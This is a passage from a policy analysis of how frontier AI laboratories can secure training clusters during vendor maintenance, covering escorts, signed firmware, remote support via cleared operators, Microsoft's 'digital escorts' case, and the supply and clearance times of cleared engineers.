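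| Repair visits per week | One escort | Two escorts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 hours (half a full-time job) | 40 hours (1 full-time job) |
| 20 | 80 hours (2 jobs) | 160 hours (4 jobs) |
| 56 | 224 hours (5.6 jobs) | 448 hours (11.2 jobs) |

Two escorts seems the better reading. The laboratory hasn't authorised the engineer to be in the room alone, and with one escort, only an outsider would see what the escort does.

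The last row covers the case where an outside engineer repairs all eight of the server crashes a day estimated earlier for 100,000 GPUs. That is a high estimate, since a laboratory's own staff would handle most crashes. Even 11 full-time jobs would cost little compared with a cluster of that size, but every escort must hold SenL-5, and a laboratory would want as few people as possible to hold it.

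Keeping escorts available may cost more than escorting the visits. If vendors could come at any hour, two escorts would have to be on duty at all times. That would take at least 8.4 people, or 4.2 for each post, even if there were only a handful of visits.

The laboratory can reduce the load by grouping repairs into fewer visits. Three repairs in one visit would take eight hours instead of 12, if staff can test the trays together. At 56 repairs a week, this would cut the total with one escort from 224 hours to about 150. The laboratory would need enough spare servers to keep the job running while broken ones wait. A SenL-5 employee already working in the room might also count as the second person, although the draft doesn't specify how close they must be.

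Bring-up requires many more escorts. If 30 vendor engineers worked 40 hours a week on a new cluster, assigning two escorts to each would take 60 full-time escorts. Assigning two escorts to every five engineers would take only 12, but two people can't closely follow five engineers working in different racks. A laboratory could reasonably relax the rules before any weights arrive, but it would then have to worry about what the engineers might have left in the machines.

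### Whether an escort can detect sabotage

An escort can stop a visitor from reading a screen or pocketing a drive, but sabotage is much harder to spot. If an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service installs a network card with altered firmware, an escort who doesn't know the hardware can't tell this from an honest repair. Critics can therefore argue that escorting protects a laboratory's secrets but not the integrity of its machines.

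NIST's explanation of MA-5(1) gives this view some support. It describes the aim as denying visitors "visual and electronic access" to protected information and doesn't mention tampering. Tampering could also do serious damage. Guo and Tomlinson warn that firmware runs below the operating system with high privileges, and that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. The SL5 draft assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts. Such an attacker could easily afford to recruit a service engineer.

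An escort who can't follow the work may also fail to protect secrets. A diagnostic program that copies a server's memory to a disk may look the same on screen as one that tests the memory. Microsoft's use of "digital escorts" to supervise remote engineers raised a similar concern.

#### Qualified escorts

The simplest solution is to use escorts who understand the work, as MA-5(1) already requires. NIST applies the same principle to wiping storage. *MP-6 Media Sanitization*, which reproduces part of NIST's catalogue, includes an optional rule that requires two technically qualified people to do the job together, so that the second can check the work as well as witness it. The SL5 draft could easily add a requirement for technically qualified escorts to PE-2(3).

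The laboratory would then need people who hold its highest level of trust and also know GPU hardware. Anyone who understands tray replacement well enough to notice sabotage could probably learn to do it without the vendor. The laboratory calls in a specialist for a firmware fault because its own staff don't understand the problem, so it is unlikely to have an escort who does.

A written procedure can make up for some of this. If the vendor and the laboratory agree on every step in advance, the escort only has to notice a departure from the plan and stop the work. This works for a tray replacement, but an engineer investigating an unknown fault can't list every step beforehand.

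#### Signed firmware

Hardware can make some checks that an escort can't. Weight Enclaves, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. The chip checks the signature with a key that the manufacturer built into it, so even someone with full control of the server can't load unsigned firmware. When the chip starts, it also records what firmware it is running and signs the record, which staff can verify remotely after the engineer has left.

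This would stop an engineer from installing home-made firmware on a GPU, but it wouldn't stop malicious firmware that someone inside the manufacturer had got signed. The draft's detailed requirements also apply only to accelerators, so they might not cover the altered network card. The draft leaves start-up checks on other components to existing government frameworks.

Current hardware is inadequate even for accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's CPU for memory isolation and code checks. They add that commercial chip makers don't design against physical attacks, yet a visiting engineer has the access needed to carry one out. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

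#### Tests after the work

The laboratory can also inspect the replacement parts. The SL5 draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. Staff could compare a new tray with one they already trust, seal the new one until the engineer arrives, and inspect it again after the visit.

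These checks are useful but slow, and they find only what the inspectors know to look for. A hidden component that does nothing for six months could pass every performance test. In control MA-7, NIST suggests limiting repairs in the field and doing them at a trusted facility instead, where quality checks may be more rigorous. The visitor would then only swap complete trays, without opening them.

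Clearing the engineer wouldn't remove the need for any of this. A cleared engineer can also be a spy, or can unknowingly install a part that someone tampered with at the factory. A laboratory's choice between a cleared and an uncleared engineer depends on how much risk the uncleared one adds. The added risk is probably small if the engineer swaps an inspected tray in a server with no data in it while someone who knows the procedure watches. It is much larger if the engineer has administrator rights on a running server and the escort can't tell what the commands do.

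## Remote-only support through cleared operators

Escorts are least useful when an uncleared engineer has administrator rights on a running server. Remote-only support avoids that situation because a cleared operator types the commands and swaps the parts while the engineer advises from the vendor's office. The operator must then follow instructions from someone who knows the equipment better.

### An operator's job at xAI

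The AI company xAI has advertised for someone to install and run its models at classified US government sites. The job notice, *Member of Technical Staff*, has since closed. It required an active Top Secret clearance, access to compartmented intelligence and a counterintelligence polygraph. The job paid $180,000 to $440,000 a year plus equity and involved up to 75% travel.

The recruit would rack Dell servers with NVIDIA B200 chips, cable them to InfiniBand and Ethernet switches, and install an operating system on each machine. The sites have no internet access, so all the software has to arrive in packages prepared beforehand. The recruit would also set up monitoring, run security scans, test the whole system before it served users, and take on-call duty.

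Uncleared colleagues build most of what the operator installs. They prepare software packages, switch configurations and operating system images on unclassified machines, and sign the files cryptographically. The files reach the site on physical media or through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The operator verifies the signatures, installs the files and runs acceptance tests. If the tests fail, the operator restores the previous version.

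An inbound diode lets data into the site but not out, so xAI's developers can deliver a fix quickly but learn whether it worked only when someone on site reports through an approved channel. The monitoring system also runs entirely on site, so the developers presumably have no live view of the machines.

For network faults, xAI describes the recruit as a "keyboard operator" who enters commands on the classified switches while a network architect directs the session, either on site or through an approved channel. For complex problems affecting the models running on the GPUs, the recruit consults uncleared engineers, also through approved channels. xAI warned applicants to expect "limited real-time support from uncleared teams".

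xAI required at least five years of infrastructure work, including hands-on experience in data centres. Experience with NVIDIA's drivers, communication software and network cards was only a preference. Some of HPE's notices for cleared staff also asked for little experience with large clusters. An operator hired on these terms could install a cluster from good instructions but might need a lot of help with an unfamiliar GPU fault. xAI didn't explain how the operator would get that help from NVIDIA or Dell.

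The job notice is good evidence that a frontier company plans to support GPU clusters this way. But the job involves inference, which means running finished models for users, and a server failure disrupts inference much less than it disrupts training. We therefore can't infer from the notice whether the arrangement would work for a large training run.

### Remote maintenance and the air gap

NIST's control MA-4 covers "nonlocal" maintenance, in which the person doing the work reaches the system over a network. The network can be internal, so the rule also applies to an engineer working from another room. According to STIGViewer's *Nonlocal Maintenance*, which reproduces the control, an organisation has to:

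- approve and monitor the work
- allow only tools that fit its policy and appear in the system's security plan
- use strong authentication to start each session
- keep records
- close the connection when the work is finished.

Strong authentication requires more than a password. One example in CSF Tools' *MA-4* is a certificate on a physical token that the engineer unlocks with a password or fingerprint. An enhancement to the control requires the organisation to log sessions and review the logs for unusual behaviour.

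For the most sensitive systems, NIST adds a requirement that The Aerospace Corporation's *MA-4(3)* gives in full. Either the engineer works from a computer with security comparable to that of the system under repair, or the site removes the faulty component and wipes it before the engineer connects. In the second case, staff inspect the component for malicious software after the work and wipe it again before putting it back.

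Few vendors could easily meet the first condition for a frontier cluster, because they would need a support office about as secure as the cluster itself. The second could work well for a single bad server. Staff could wipe the server, move it to an ordinary room, connect it to the vendor and let the engineer run as many tests as needed. But the engineer would see only faults that still occur away from the cluster and its real workload.

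An air gap rules out remote sessions on the cluster, but what else it rules out depends on the definition. Josefowitz (2022) quotes one in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to an industry mailing list. Under that definition, the two systems have no physical connection and people move all data between them by hand. xAI calls its sites air-gapped, but they wouldn't meet this definition because a data diode automates deliveries.

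The US government's NIST glossary uses "air gap" differently in its entry for *logical perimeter*, where it means the point at which an appropriate authority reliably reviews what comes out of a system. This meaning is more useful for vendor support because it covers conversations as well as files. An operator who reads an error message to NVIDIA over the phone has sent information out of the cluster. Either a reviewer has to approve the message first, or the site needs clear rules about what operators may say.

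### Microsoft's digital escorts

The best-documented case of experts working through cleared operators is the US Defense Department's cloud computing. In July 2025, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the department's systems for nearly a decade. US citizens with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", entered the engineers' commands.

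These were unclassified systems with no air gap, though they held sensitive data, including material that directly supports military operations. The engineers and escorts could talk live, which would be much harder at a site that reviews everything it sends out.

Microsoft created the arrangement because the department allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle this data, and many of Microsoft's engineers were abroad. Indy Crowley, who negotiated for Microsoft, told ProPublica that officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. Microsoft thought this would make the service too expensive, and Crowley called escorts "the path of least resistance".

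#### From ticket to command

When a cloud product needed support, an engineer in China filed a ticket to take on the work. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket, and the two met on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or reading logs to find a fault, and sent the commands. The escort copied and pasted them into the federal system.

Microsoft hired many of the escorts through staffing companies. At one, Insight Global, a team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions with China-based engineers each month. Insight Global advertised the job at $18 to $28 an hour, according to a 2026 ProPublica podcast. Full-time, that is about $37,000 to $58,000 a year, and even the top of that range is less than a third of xAI's minimum salary. The main requirement was a clearance, and most technical skills were optional.

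Escorts often couldn't tell what the commands would do. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, although he thought it could disrupt only a limited range of systems. The escort said training didn't solve the problem because the work was too varied for anyone to learn all of it.

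#### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft said its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it trained escorts to protect data and use the relevant commands. A Microsoft employee in the United States reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox, and automated checks scanned code for vulnerabilities. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the arrangement, said strict controls, including audit logs, left minimal risk.

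These controls may have worked, and there is no public evidence that any of the engineers misused their position. But Microsoft wouldn't explain Lockbox in detail, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer examined each command or only the general request. An audit log can help investigators after an attack, but it doesn't stop a harmful command from running. The anonymous escort expected Microsoft to eventually catch an attack, but didn't know whether it would do so before the attack did damage.

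Microsoft also said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica obtained the company's February 2025 security plan, which described how screened operators gave "escorted access" to unscreened staff. The plan didn't mention that some of the unscreened staff were foreigners working abroad. FedRAMP now advises cloud providers to document any nationality requirements for maintenance staff, or to state that they have none.

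The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's computing, said it used escorts for "advanced problem diagnosis and resolution" by industry experts. A secured AI cluster would need outside experts for the same reason. But many of the tasks in ProPublica's account were routine, such as installing updates, and competent operators could have done them alone. Microsoft seems to have relied on escorts partly because using its existing engineers cost less than hiring new American ones.

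#### The rules since July 2025

On 18 July 2025, three days after the first report, Microsoft announced that it had stopped using China-based engineers to support the Defense Department's cloud, ProPublica reported. The Pentagon ordered a review of cloud providers' insider-threat programmes the same day, according to GovWin IQ's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors*.

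Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain the department's systems. But in August his department told ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers with "view-only" access might be an acceptable risk, depending on their country. Later that month Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit, and an investigation into whether the China-based engineers had compromised national security. By July 2026 the Pentagon still wouldn't tell ProPublica whether the investigation had found anything.

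The department's September 2025 rules addressed the problem of unqualified escorts. According to ProPublica, they require the escort to be technically qualified in the system or code involved and the engineer to come from a "non-adversarial" country. Cloud providers must keep logs that identify both people and record the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

In December 2025 President Trump signed a defence law that bans direct or indirect access to the department's cloud from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, ProPublica reported. Accounts differ on whether the ban depends on people's location or citizenship. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain countries. According to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), the ban covers those countries'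 citizens, even when an American supervises them, and also applies to receiving information from the system.

The difference could matter a great deal to a chip maker. If the ban depends on citizenship, a Chinese citizen working at NVIDIA's California headquarters might not be allowed to read even a log the site had approved for release. NVIDIA would then have to check the citizenship of the firmware developers who assist its support desk, as well as that of the engineer who answered the call.

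DISA revised its security guide again on 30 June 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) reads the new version as allowing escorts only for physical visits by people with no electronic access, such as cleaners and delivery workers. Anyone who runs commands, views protected information or provides technical support would have to meet the personnel requirements themselves, starting with a government background investigation. InfusionPoints sells help with these assessments, so it has some interest in a strict reading. If that reading is right, an unscreened expert could no longer provide support, even with a qualified escort.

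These rules apply to the Defense Department's cloud, not to a private laboratory's own cluster. A laboratory could still have the same problem if its operators pasted in commands they didn't understand. The SL5 draft's ban on untested and unsigned scripts in a Weight Enclave would prevent the simplest version of this, but it would also slow each new attempt at diagnosis.

### What the outside expert loses

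Secured sites review what they send out because support tickets and crash dumps can reveal protected information. Even ordinary technical data may be sensitive. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), a proposed version of the cloud ban, listed system configurations, network architecture, performance metrics and access logs among the details an outsider could learn. An engineer diagnosing a slow cluster would want most of these.

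Remote-only support takes away four things that an engineer with direct access would have:

- Live telemetry is the continuous stream of measurements from the machines. An export usually covers a period and a set of measurements that someone chose in advance. The faulty GPUs in the job on 2,560 H800 chips slowed down for as little as 0.1 milliseconds at a time, so an export of one-minute averages would almost certainly have hidden the problem.
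- Full logs contain details that a reviewer may remove, such as file names, network addresses and the sizes of messages between GPUs. Message sizes can give away something about a model's structure, but they also help explain why a network is slow. Reviewers may find Blackwell's raw diagnostic data particularly hard to approve, because they can't easily tell what it reveals.
- Quick experiments let an engineer change one setting, watch the result and choose the next test. NVIDIA's engineers tried several software versions and communication options before they found the setting that was slowing the GB300 cluster. With remote-only support, each result might have to go through a review.
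- Comparison with other customers helps an engineer recognise a known defect. A copy of the vendor's bug database inside the boundary will be out of date as soon as the vendor adds a new case. If the laboratory won't disclose its firmware versions or workload, the vendor may also fail to connect its fault with the same fault elsewhere.

The operator can make up for some of this by writing a good description. "Training slows every 40 minutes on racks that share a switch" could be more useful than a large file of heavily edited logs, and a reviewer could approve it in seconds. But the operator has to notice the pattern before they can describe it.

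### What the delay costs

No laboratory has published how long an export review takes at a secured AI cluster, so the figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose a diagnosis takes ten rounds. In each round, the engineer requests a test, the operator runs it and the engineer studies the result. A round takes 15 minutes with direct access and a day with reviewed exports, including the wait for the reviewer and the vendor.

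The cluster has 100,000 GPUs in servers of eight. NVIDIA's estimate of $1 million a day for 8,000 idle GPUs gives a cost of $125 per GPU per day. The loss is then:

GPU hours lost = GPUs affected × share of their output lost × rounds × hours per round

Ten rounds take 2.5 hours with direct access and 240 hours with reviewed exports.

| Fault | GPU hours lost with direct access | GPU hours lost with reviewed exports | Extra cost of the exports |
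|---|---|---|---|
| The whole cluster stops | 250,000 | 24 million | About $124 million |
| The whole cluster runs 10% slow | 25,000 | 2.4 million | About $12 million |
| One server is in quarantine | 20 | 1,920 | About $9,900 |

Reviewing exports makes diagnosis 96 times longer in every case, but the cost of the delay depends mainly on how much of the cluster is out of use. Each extra day costs $12.5 million if the whole cluster has stopped and $1,000 if one server is down.

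A ten-day stop of the whole cluster is an extreme case. If the problem began with a software update, the operator would normally restore the previous version and resume training. A long stop is more likely during bring-up, when there may be no earlier working version to restore. For a running cluster, a 10% slowdown is more realistic, and NVIDIA often finds performance gaps of about that size.

The assumption of one day per round also depends on staffing. If reviewers and vendor specialists were available around the clock and could finish each round in two hours, ten rounds would take 20 hours, and stopping the whole cluster would cost about $10 million instead of $125 million. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people, which is cheap by comparison. But the reviewers would have to understand the data well enough to approve it quickly, and the vendor would have to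 provide equally prompt support.

The operator can also run several tests before each export. At three tests per round, ten tests would need four rounds, or four days at the slower rate. This works if the engineer can choose the tests in advance, but the result of one test often determines which to run next.

### When a runbook is enough

Supporters of remote-only support can reasonably reply that few faults need a ten-round diagnosis. Operators can handle most faults with a runbook, a written procedure that lists the steps to take for each symptom. NVIDIA's catalogue of Xid codes works much like one, and the resets at IBM and server removals at ByteDance were also routine.

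xAI planned to rely on runbooks too. Its operator would write procedures for each site and teach the customer's staff to read the dashboards, respond to alerts and carry out basic tasks. With up to 75% travel across classified facilities, the operator couldn't always be at the site where something broke, so the customer's staff would probably handle many routine faults themselves.

The numbers support this argument for single servers. Suppose runbooks resolve 90% of the 250 monthly server crashes estimated earlier for a 100,000-GPU cluster, and the other 25 each need ten days of remote diagnosis. On average, about eight of the cluster's 12,500 servers would be waiting for a diagnosis. Even if all 250 needed ten days, about 83 would be waiting, which is less than 1% of the cluster and far below the share that IBM kept in reserve.

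Runbooks help less with faults that affect the whole cluster, because these faults are rarer and more varied. A ten-day stop of the whole cluster would waste as many GPU hours as 12,500 ten-day quarantines of single servers, which is more than 40 years of quarantines at 25 a month. Runbooks help least when hardware is new and nobody has seen its common faults yet.

A laboratory could therefore use remote-only support for most single-server faults without losing much computing time. It has a much stronger reason to bring specialists on site, as cleared residents or under escort, during bring-up and when a fault stops or slows the whole job.

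## Whether vendors can supply enough cleared engineers

A pessimist can argue that vendors won't have enough cleared specialists to send to laboratories for bring-up, or for a fault that stops the whole cluster. Large clusters need many engineers, few of the vendors' engineers are eligible for a clearance, and the government takes most of a year to clear each one. Intelligence agencies, defence contractors and cloud companies also want to hire the same people.

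The argument applies mainly to government-classified clusters. A private laboratory that does its own vetting avoids most of the limits on eligibility and time, but it would need just as many engineers.

### How many engineers a cluster needs

A simple model gives the number of resident engineers for repairs:

Engineer-hours per day = faults per day × share needing a vendor on site × hours per case × engineers per case

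Dividing the daily engineer-hours by 24 gives the average number of engineers at work at any moment. Rounded up, that is the number of posts the vendors must fill around the clock. Each post takes about five people, including cover for holidays, illness and training.

The fault rates below come from real clusters, scaled to 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers. IBM's rate of server crashes gives eight faults a day, the rate of interruptions in Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs gives about 29, and Meta's expectation of a failure every 18 minutes gives 80. The other inputs are assumptions, because no public source gives the share of faults that need a vendor or the time each one takes. Specialist posts are for experts in GPU firmware, networking, storage or cooling, who handle faults the repair technicians can't explain.

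| One site with 100,000 GPUs | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults per day | 8 | 29 | 80 |
| Share needing a vendor on site | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Hours per case | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Engineers per case | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Engineer-hours per day | 1.6 | 43.5 | 320 |
| Repair posts | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Specialist posts | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Resident engineers | 5 | 20 | 90 |

In the low case, the engineer on duty is busy about 7% of the time, and the site needs five people only because one must always be there. The high case is deliberately severe, sending a pair of vendor engineers to half of all interruptions even though many end with a restart. If the laboratory's technicians took over most of the repairs and the vendors' share fell to 10%, the high case would need 35 residents instead of 90. If instead the fault rate fell to 29 a day and everything else stayed the same, it would need 45.

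Bring-up needs a larger team for a shorter time. Vendors don't publish the size of these teams, so the model uses assumed sizes of 30, 60 or 100 people. A team can move to another site when it finishes, so the number of sites it can serve in a year depends on how long each one takes. NVIDIA's figure of three weeks for installation is optimistic. NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* reports that the drug company Eli Lilly's cluster of just over 1,000 GPUs took four months to assemble, and presents this as fast. At that pace, one team could serve three sites a year.

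For five sites, the low case assumes one team visits them all in turn, and the middle case assumes two teams. In the high case, every site takes delivery at once and needs its own team.

| Cleared vendor engineers | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents at one site | 5 | 20 | 90 |
| One bring-up team | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Total for one site | 35 | 80 | 190 |
| Total for five sites | 55 | 220 | 950 |

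The range is wide, but even its upper end of 950 people, spread over several vendors, is small compared with the 42,000 that NVIDIA alone employs. However, most of those 42,000 design chips or write software and have never brought up a customer's cluster. The people in the table also aren't interchangeable. A site with 89 of its 90 residents could still be stuck if the missing one is the only person who understands the network card's firmware.

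### How many engineers are eligible

Only US citizens can hold a US personnel clearance, and about half of NVIDIA's staff work outside the Americas. NVIDIA reports that 50.5% work in the Americas, 20.5% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 16.4% in the Asia-Pacific region and 12.6% in India. About 21,000 people work in the Americas, some of them outside the United States.

NVIDIA doesn't publish how many of its American staff are citizens, but visa records give a rough idea. To employ someone on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled foreign workers, a company must first file an application with the Labor Department. Ellis' *Nvidia Corporation* (2026), a page from an immigration services company, counts 2,536 of these filings by NVIDIA in 2026 up to late September, compared with 1,041 in all of 2023. NDTV reports that NVIDIA's certified H-1B positions rose from about 1,000 to 1,200 in the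 first half of the fiscal year, while approvals at Google and Amazon fell sharply.

Ellis and MyVisaJobs' *Nvidia Corporation* both list NVIDIA as "H-1B dependent". A large employer legally qualifies as H-1B dependent when at least 15% of its US workforce hold H-1B visas. If the label is right, non-citizens must make up more than 15% of NVIDIA's US workforce, because they also include permanent residents.

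The filings are a poor measure of headcount. A company may have to file again when a visa holder changes jobs or renews a visa, and one filing can cover several positions. Ellis calculates that NVIDIA's filings since 2016 cover 152,583 positions, more than three times the company's workforce.

The job titles are more useful. Most of NVIDIA's filings in September 2026 were for chip designers and systems software engineers, with only an occasional customer-facing post, such as a professional services architect in Texas. WARN Firehose's *Nvidia*, another compilation of the same kind of records, lists 4,178 filings, of which 46 were for solutions architects. The filings suggest that citizenship is a bigger obstacle among the people who write drivers and firmware than among those who visit customers, though NVIDIA may employ fewer solutions architects than software engineers.

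Vendors can also choose whom they hire for government work. NVIDIA accepted only US citizens for the federal architect job that involves visiting data centres during bring-up. It asked for at least six years' experience and offered a base salary of $184,000 to $356,500, depending on level, plus equity.

Veterans are a natural source of recruits, since many have held clearances. Only 1.5% of NVIDIA's US employees identify as veterans, according to the company. That is at most about 320 people, though NVIDIA probably has other employees who held clearances in earlier jobs.

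#### The network engineers in Israel

NVIDIA's networking business came from Mellanox, an Israeli company it bought in 2020. NVIDIA now has more than 5,000 employees in Israel, most of them in the northern town of Yokneam, according to the Israeli business news site CTech. Ynet's *Nvidia doubles down on its 'second home' Israel* reports that the company plans a campus in Israel for more than 10,000 people, and that the country is already its largest development centre outside the United States.

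These teams work on nearly every part of the fabric. JNS, a Jewish news agency, says NVIDIA's staff in Be'er Sheva help develop products including Spectrum-X Ethernet, Quantum-X InfiniBand, NVLink and the ConnectX network cards. In Globes' *Nvidia’s advantage is in connectivity born in Israel*, Gilad Shainer, who runs NVIDIA's networking business, said the company couldn't power the new AI models without communication chips developed in Israel. He had reason to praise the local staff to an Israeli newspaper, but the list of products supports him.

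An engineer in Yokneam who isn't a US citizen can't get a clearance, however well they know a network card's firmware. Sandia National Laboratories warns applicants that holding a second citizenship alongside the American one may also affect their access. An Israeli engineer who has become an American citizen might therefore be eligible but still face a longer or less certain process.

AMD has a similar problem with its GPUs. Its graphics business grew out of ATI Technologies, a company near Toronto that AMD bought in 2006, and AMD still has engineers there. It also has large engineering groups in India and China. Canadian citizens are no more eligible for a US clearance than Israeli citizens, although the US government would probably be more willing to share information with Canada.

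The people who design a network card don't have to enter the machine room if a cleared field engineer can collect the evidence and the site can release enough of it for them to work from. If a fault appears only in data the site won't release, the vendor needs at least one citizen whose expertise is close to the designers'. There may be very few such people for the network fabric.

### How long clearing takes

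The most recent processing times are averages for initial cases from industry. They come from an advisory committee where government officials and contractors discuss industrial security. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, published them around September 2026.

| Phase | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
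| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

Adjudication, in which officials read the investigators' findings and decide whether to grant a clearance, takes longer than the investigation at both levels. A vendor can't put an engineer to work on a classified cluster just because the investigators have finished.

#### The 60-day figure

The government also publishes a much shorter time. The Performance Accountability Council oversees reform of government vetting, and its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* shows the time for "High Risk" cases, which include Top Secret clearances, falling from 157 days to 60. The report covers the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June.

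That figure covers only the investigation. It leaves out the initiation and adjudication phases, which together average 146 days for an industry case, and the slowest tenth of cases. DCSA has switched to averaging all cases, according to ClearanceJobs, and the council plans to do the same.

If the fastest 90% of investigations take 60 days on average and all investigations together average 97, the slowest tenth must average 430 days (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 430 = 97). This estimate is rough because the 60-day figure covers government applicants as well as industry. Chip companies' engineers are probably more likely than other applicants to be among the slow cases because of their foreign contacts and travel.

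#### Whether the wait is getting longer

*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026) gives an older figure for the whole process. In early 2025, agencies took an average of 206 days to complete the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret cases, against a goal of 114. Czyz, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gave this figure in testimony to a House subcommittee in February. It isn't directly comparable with the newer average of 243 days, which includes the slowest cases and covers only industry. The older average would have been well above 206 days if it had included the slowest cases, so the process may have become faster.

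Earlier figures are less reliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 86% of the timeliness data inaccurate, a third of it by 20% or more. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that didn't follow official guidance and affected 95% of clearances completed across the government. As a result, much of what the government told Congress and the public about 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Officials told GAO they had corrected the method starting in fiscal year 2025, so some of the rise in average times that Czyz reports between 2022 and 2025 may come from the correction.

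DCSA's backlog of pending investigations is growing again. It rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 by the quarter that ended in June, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The military and other agencies sent in more requests, and cases involving alerts about people who already hold clearances tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The council treats the backlog as an early sign of delays.

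A new computer system is supposed to speed up clearances by deciding simple cases automatically. The Defense Department first planned to finish it in 2019 and now aims for the end of the 2027 fiscal year. Czyz found that the schedule still falls short of GAO's standards and nearly half of the related milestones had slipped in under a year. A vendor planning for 2027 should assume clearances will take about as long as they do now.

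#### The wait and the yearly hardware cycle

NVIDIA launched Blackwell in 2024, Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Vera Rubin in 2026. If a vendor submits an engineer's name on the day a new generation ships, an average Top Secret case ends eight months later, about four months before the next generation. Laboratories need vendors most when hardware is new, so the engineer would arrive after the months when their help is most useful.

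The wait for security clearances causes the most trouble when a vendor builds its first cleared team. Engineers don't need a new clearance for each generation of hardware, so someone cleared during the Blackwell Ultra year can work on Vera Rubin from the first day. Engineers can also learn the new racks at an ordinary commercial site while they wait for clearance.

After that, the vendor mostly has to replace people who leave. NVIDIA's staff turnover is 3.7% a year, and it gives the average for technology companies as 21.9%. At NVIDIA's rate, a cleared workforce of 950 would lose about 35 people a year. Cleared engineers might leave more often than their colleagues because they are in such demand elsewhere.

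A sudden decision is harder to handle because even an average Secret clearance case takes longer than the six months that the SL5 Task Force allows for reaching its highest security level.

### Who else wants the same people

ClearanceJobs reports that DCSA has about 984,000 industry employees enrolled in continuous vetting, the automated monitoring that has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations. This number is a reasonable upper bound on the cleared industry workforce that DCSA oversees. It includes shipbuilders, accountants and guards as well as engineers, and some people who have changed employers or left cleared work.

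Nobody has published how many cleared people can service a GPU cluster. If one in a thousand can, there are 984, about as many as five sites would need in the high case, and nearly all of them would already have jobs. If one in a hundred can, there are nearly 10,000. The evidence doesn't show which is closer, so the total number of cleared people gives little support to the view that vendors can't supply enough engineers.

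Job notices show that there is demand for these skills near the intelligence agencies and national laboratories.

| Employer or site | Clearance | Experience | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDIT, McLean, Virginia | Top Secret, compartmented access and polygraph, already held | 6 years | Running NVIDIA GPU and Cray systems |
| Unnamed employer, Bethesda, Maryland | Top Secret and compartmented access, already held | 10 years | Designing and tuning GPU clusters |
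| Unnamed employer, Fort Meade, Maryland | Top Secret, compartmented access and polygraph | Not known | GPUs, InfiniBand and Ethernet |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Tennessee | Must be able to obtain compartmented access | 8 years | Leading the design of classified clusters |

The details come from GDIT's *High Performance Computing Engineer*, a ClearanceJobs notice, Monster's *AI Operations & Infrastructure Engineer*, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Senior HPC Engineer, Classified Computing* (2026). GDIT is the information technology business of the defence contractor General Dynamics. The Bethesda notice lists an employee referral bonus of up to $10,000 for a successful hire, which suggests suitable candidates are hard to find.

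These notices don't prove a shortage, because they don't show how long the jobs stay open. Counting them may also overstate the number of openings. Another ClearanceJobs notice repeats much of the Bethesda wording but lists six years' experience instead of ten, so both may be for one programme hiring at different levels.

Some employers enlarge the pool by hiring people who don't yet hold the required clearance. Oak Ridge wants experience of classified work but will accept someone who still has to obtain it. Amazon's *Cleared Data Center Electrical Engineer, Field Engineering* advertises for an engineer to support the power equipment at sites Amazon runs for US intelligence agencies. The recruit must "obtain and maintain" a Top Secret clearance with compartmented access and a polygraph, but doesn't seem to need the clearance at the start. HPE hires technicians for Los Alamos on similar terms.

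Supply also depends on pay. GDIT expects to pay $207,386 to $280,582 for its engineer. NVIDIA's top base salary for the federal architect is about $76,000 above the top of that range, before equity, and xAI offered up to $440,000 for its operator. If a cleared resident costs the vendor $500,000 a year in total, the 90 residents in the high case would cost $45 million a year. By NVIDIA's estimate of the cost of idle GPUs, that is less than the loss from leaving a 100,000-GPU cluster idle for four days.

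A frontier laboratory could probably get the people it needs by paying for them. Officials who run government programmes might object, since many of the recruits would come from those programmes and replacing a cleared engineer could take eight months. This would harm the country more than the laboratory, but officials would have to weigh that harm if the government had classified the cluster.

### People who already have clearances

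A vendor can avoid most of the wait by hiring someone with a current clearance. The Performance Accountability Council reports that accepting someone who has already been vetted takes up to two days within the Department of War, as the government now calls the Defense Department. The vendor still needs a facility clearance and a classified contract.

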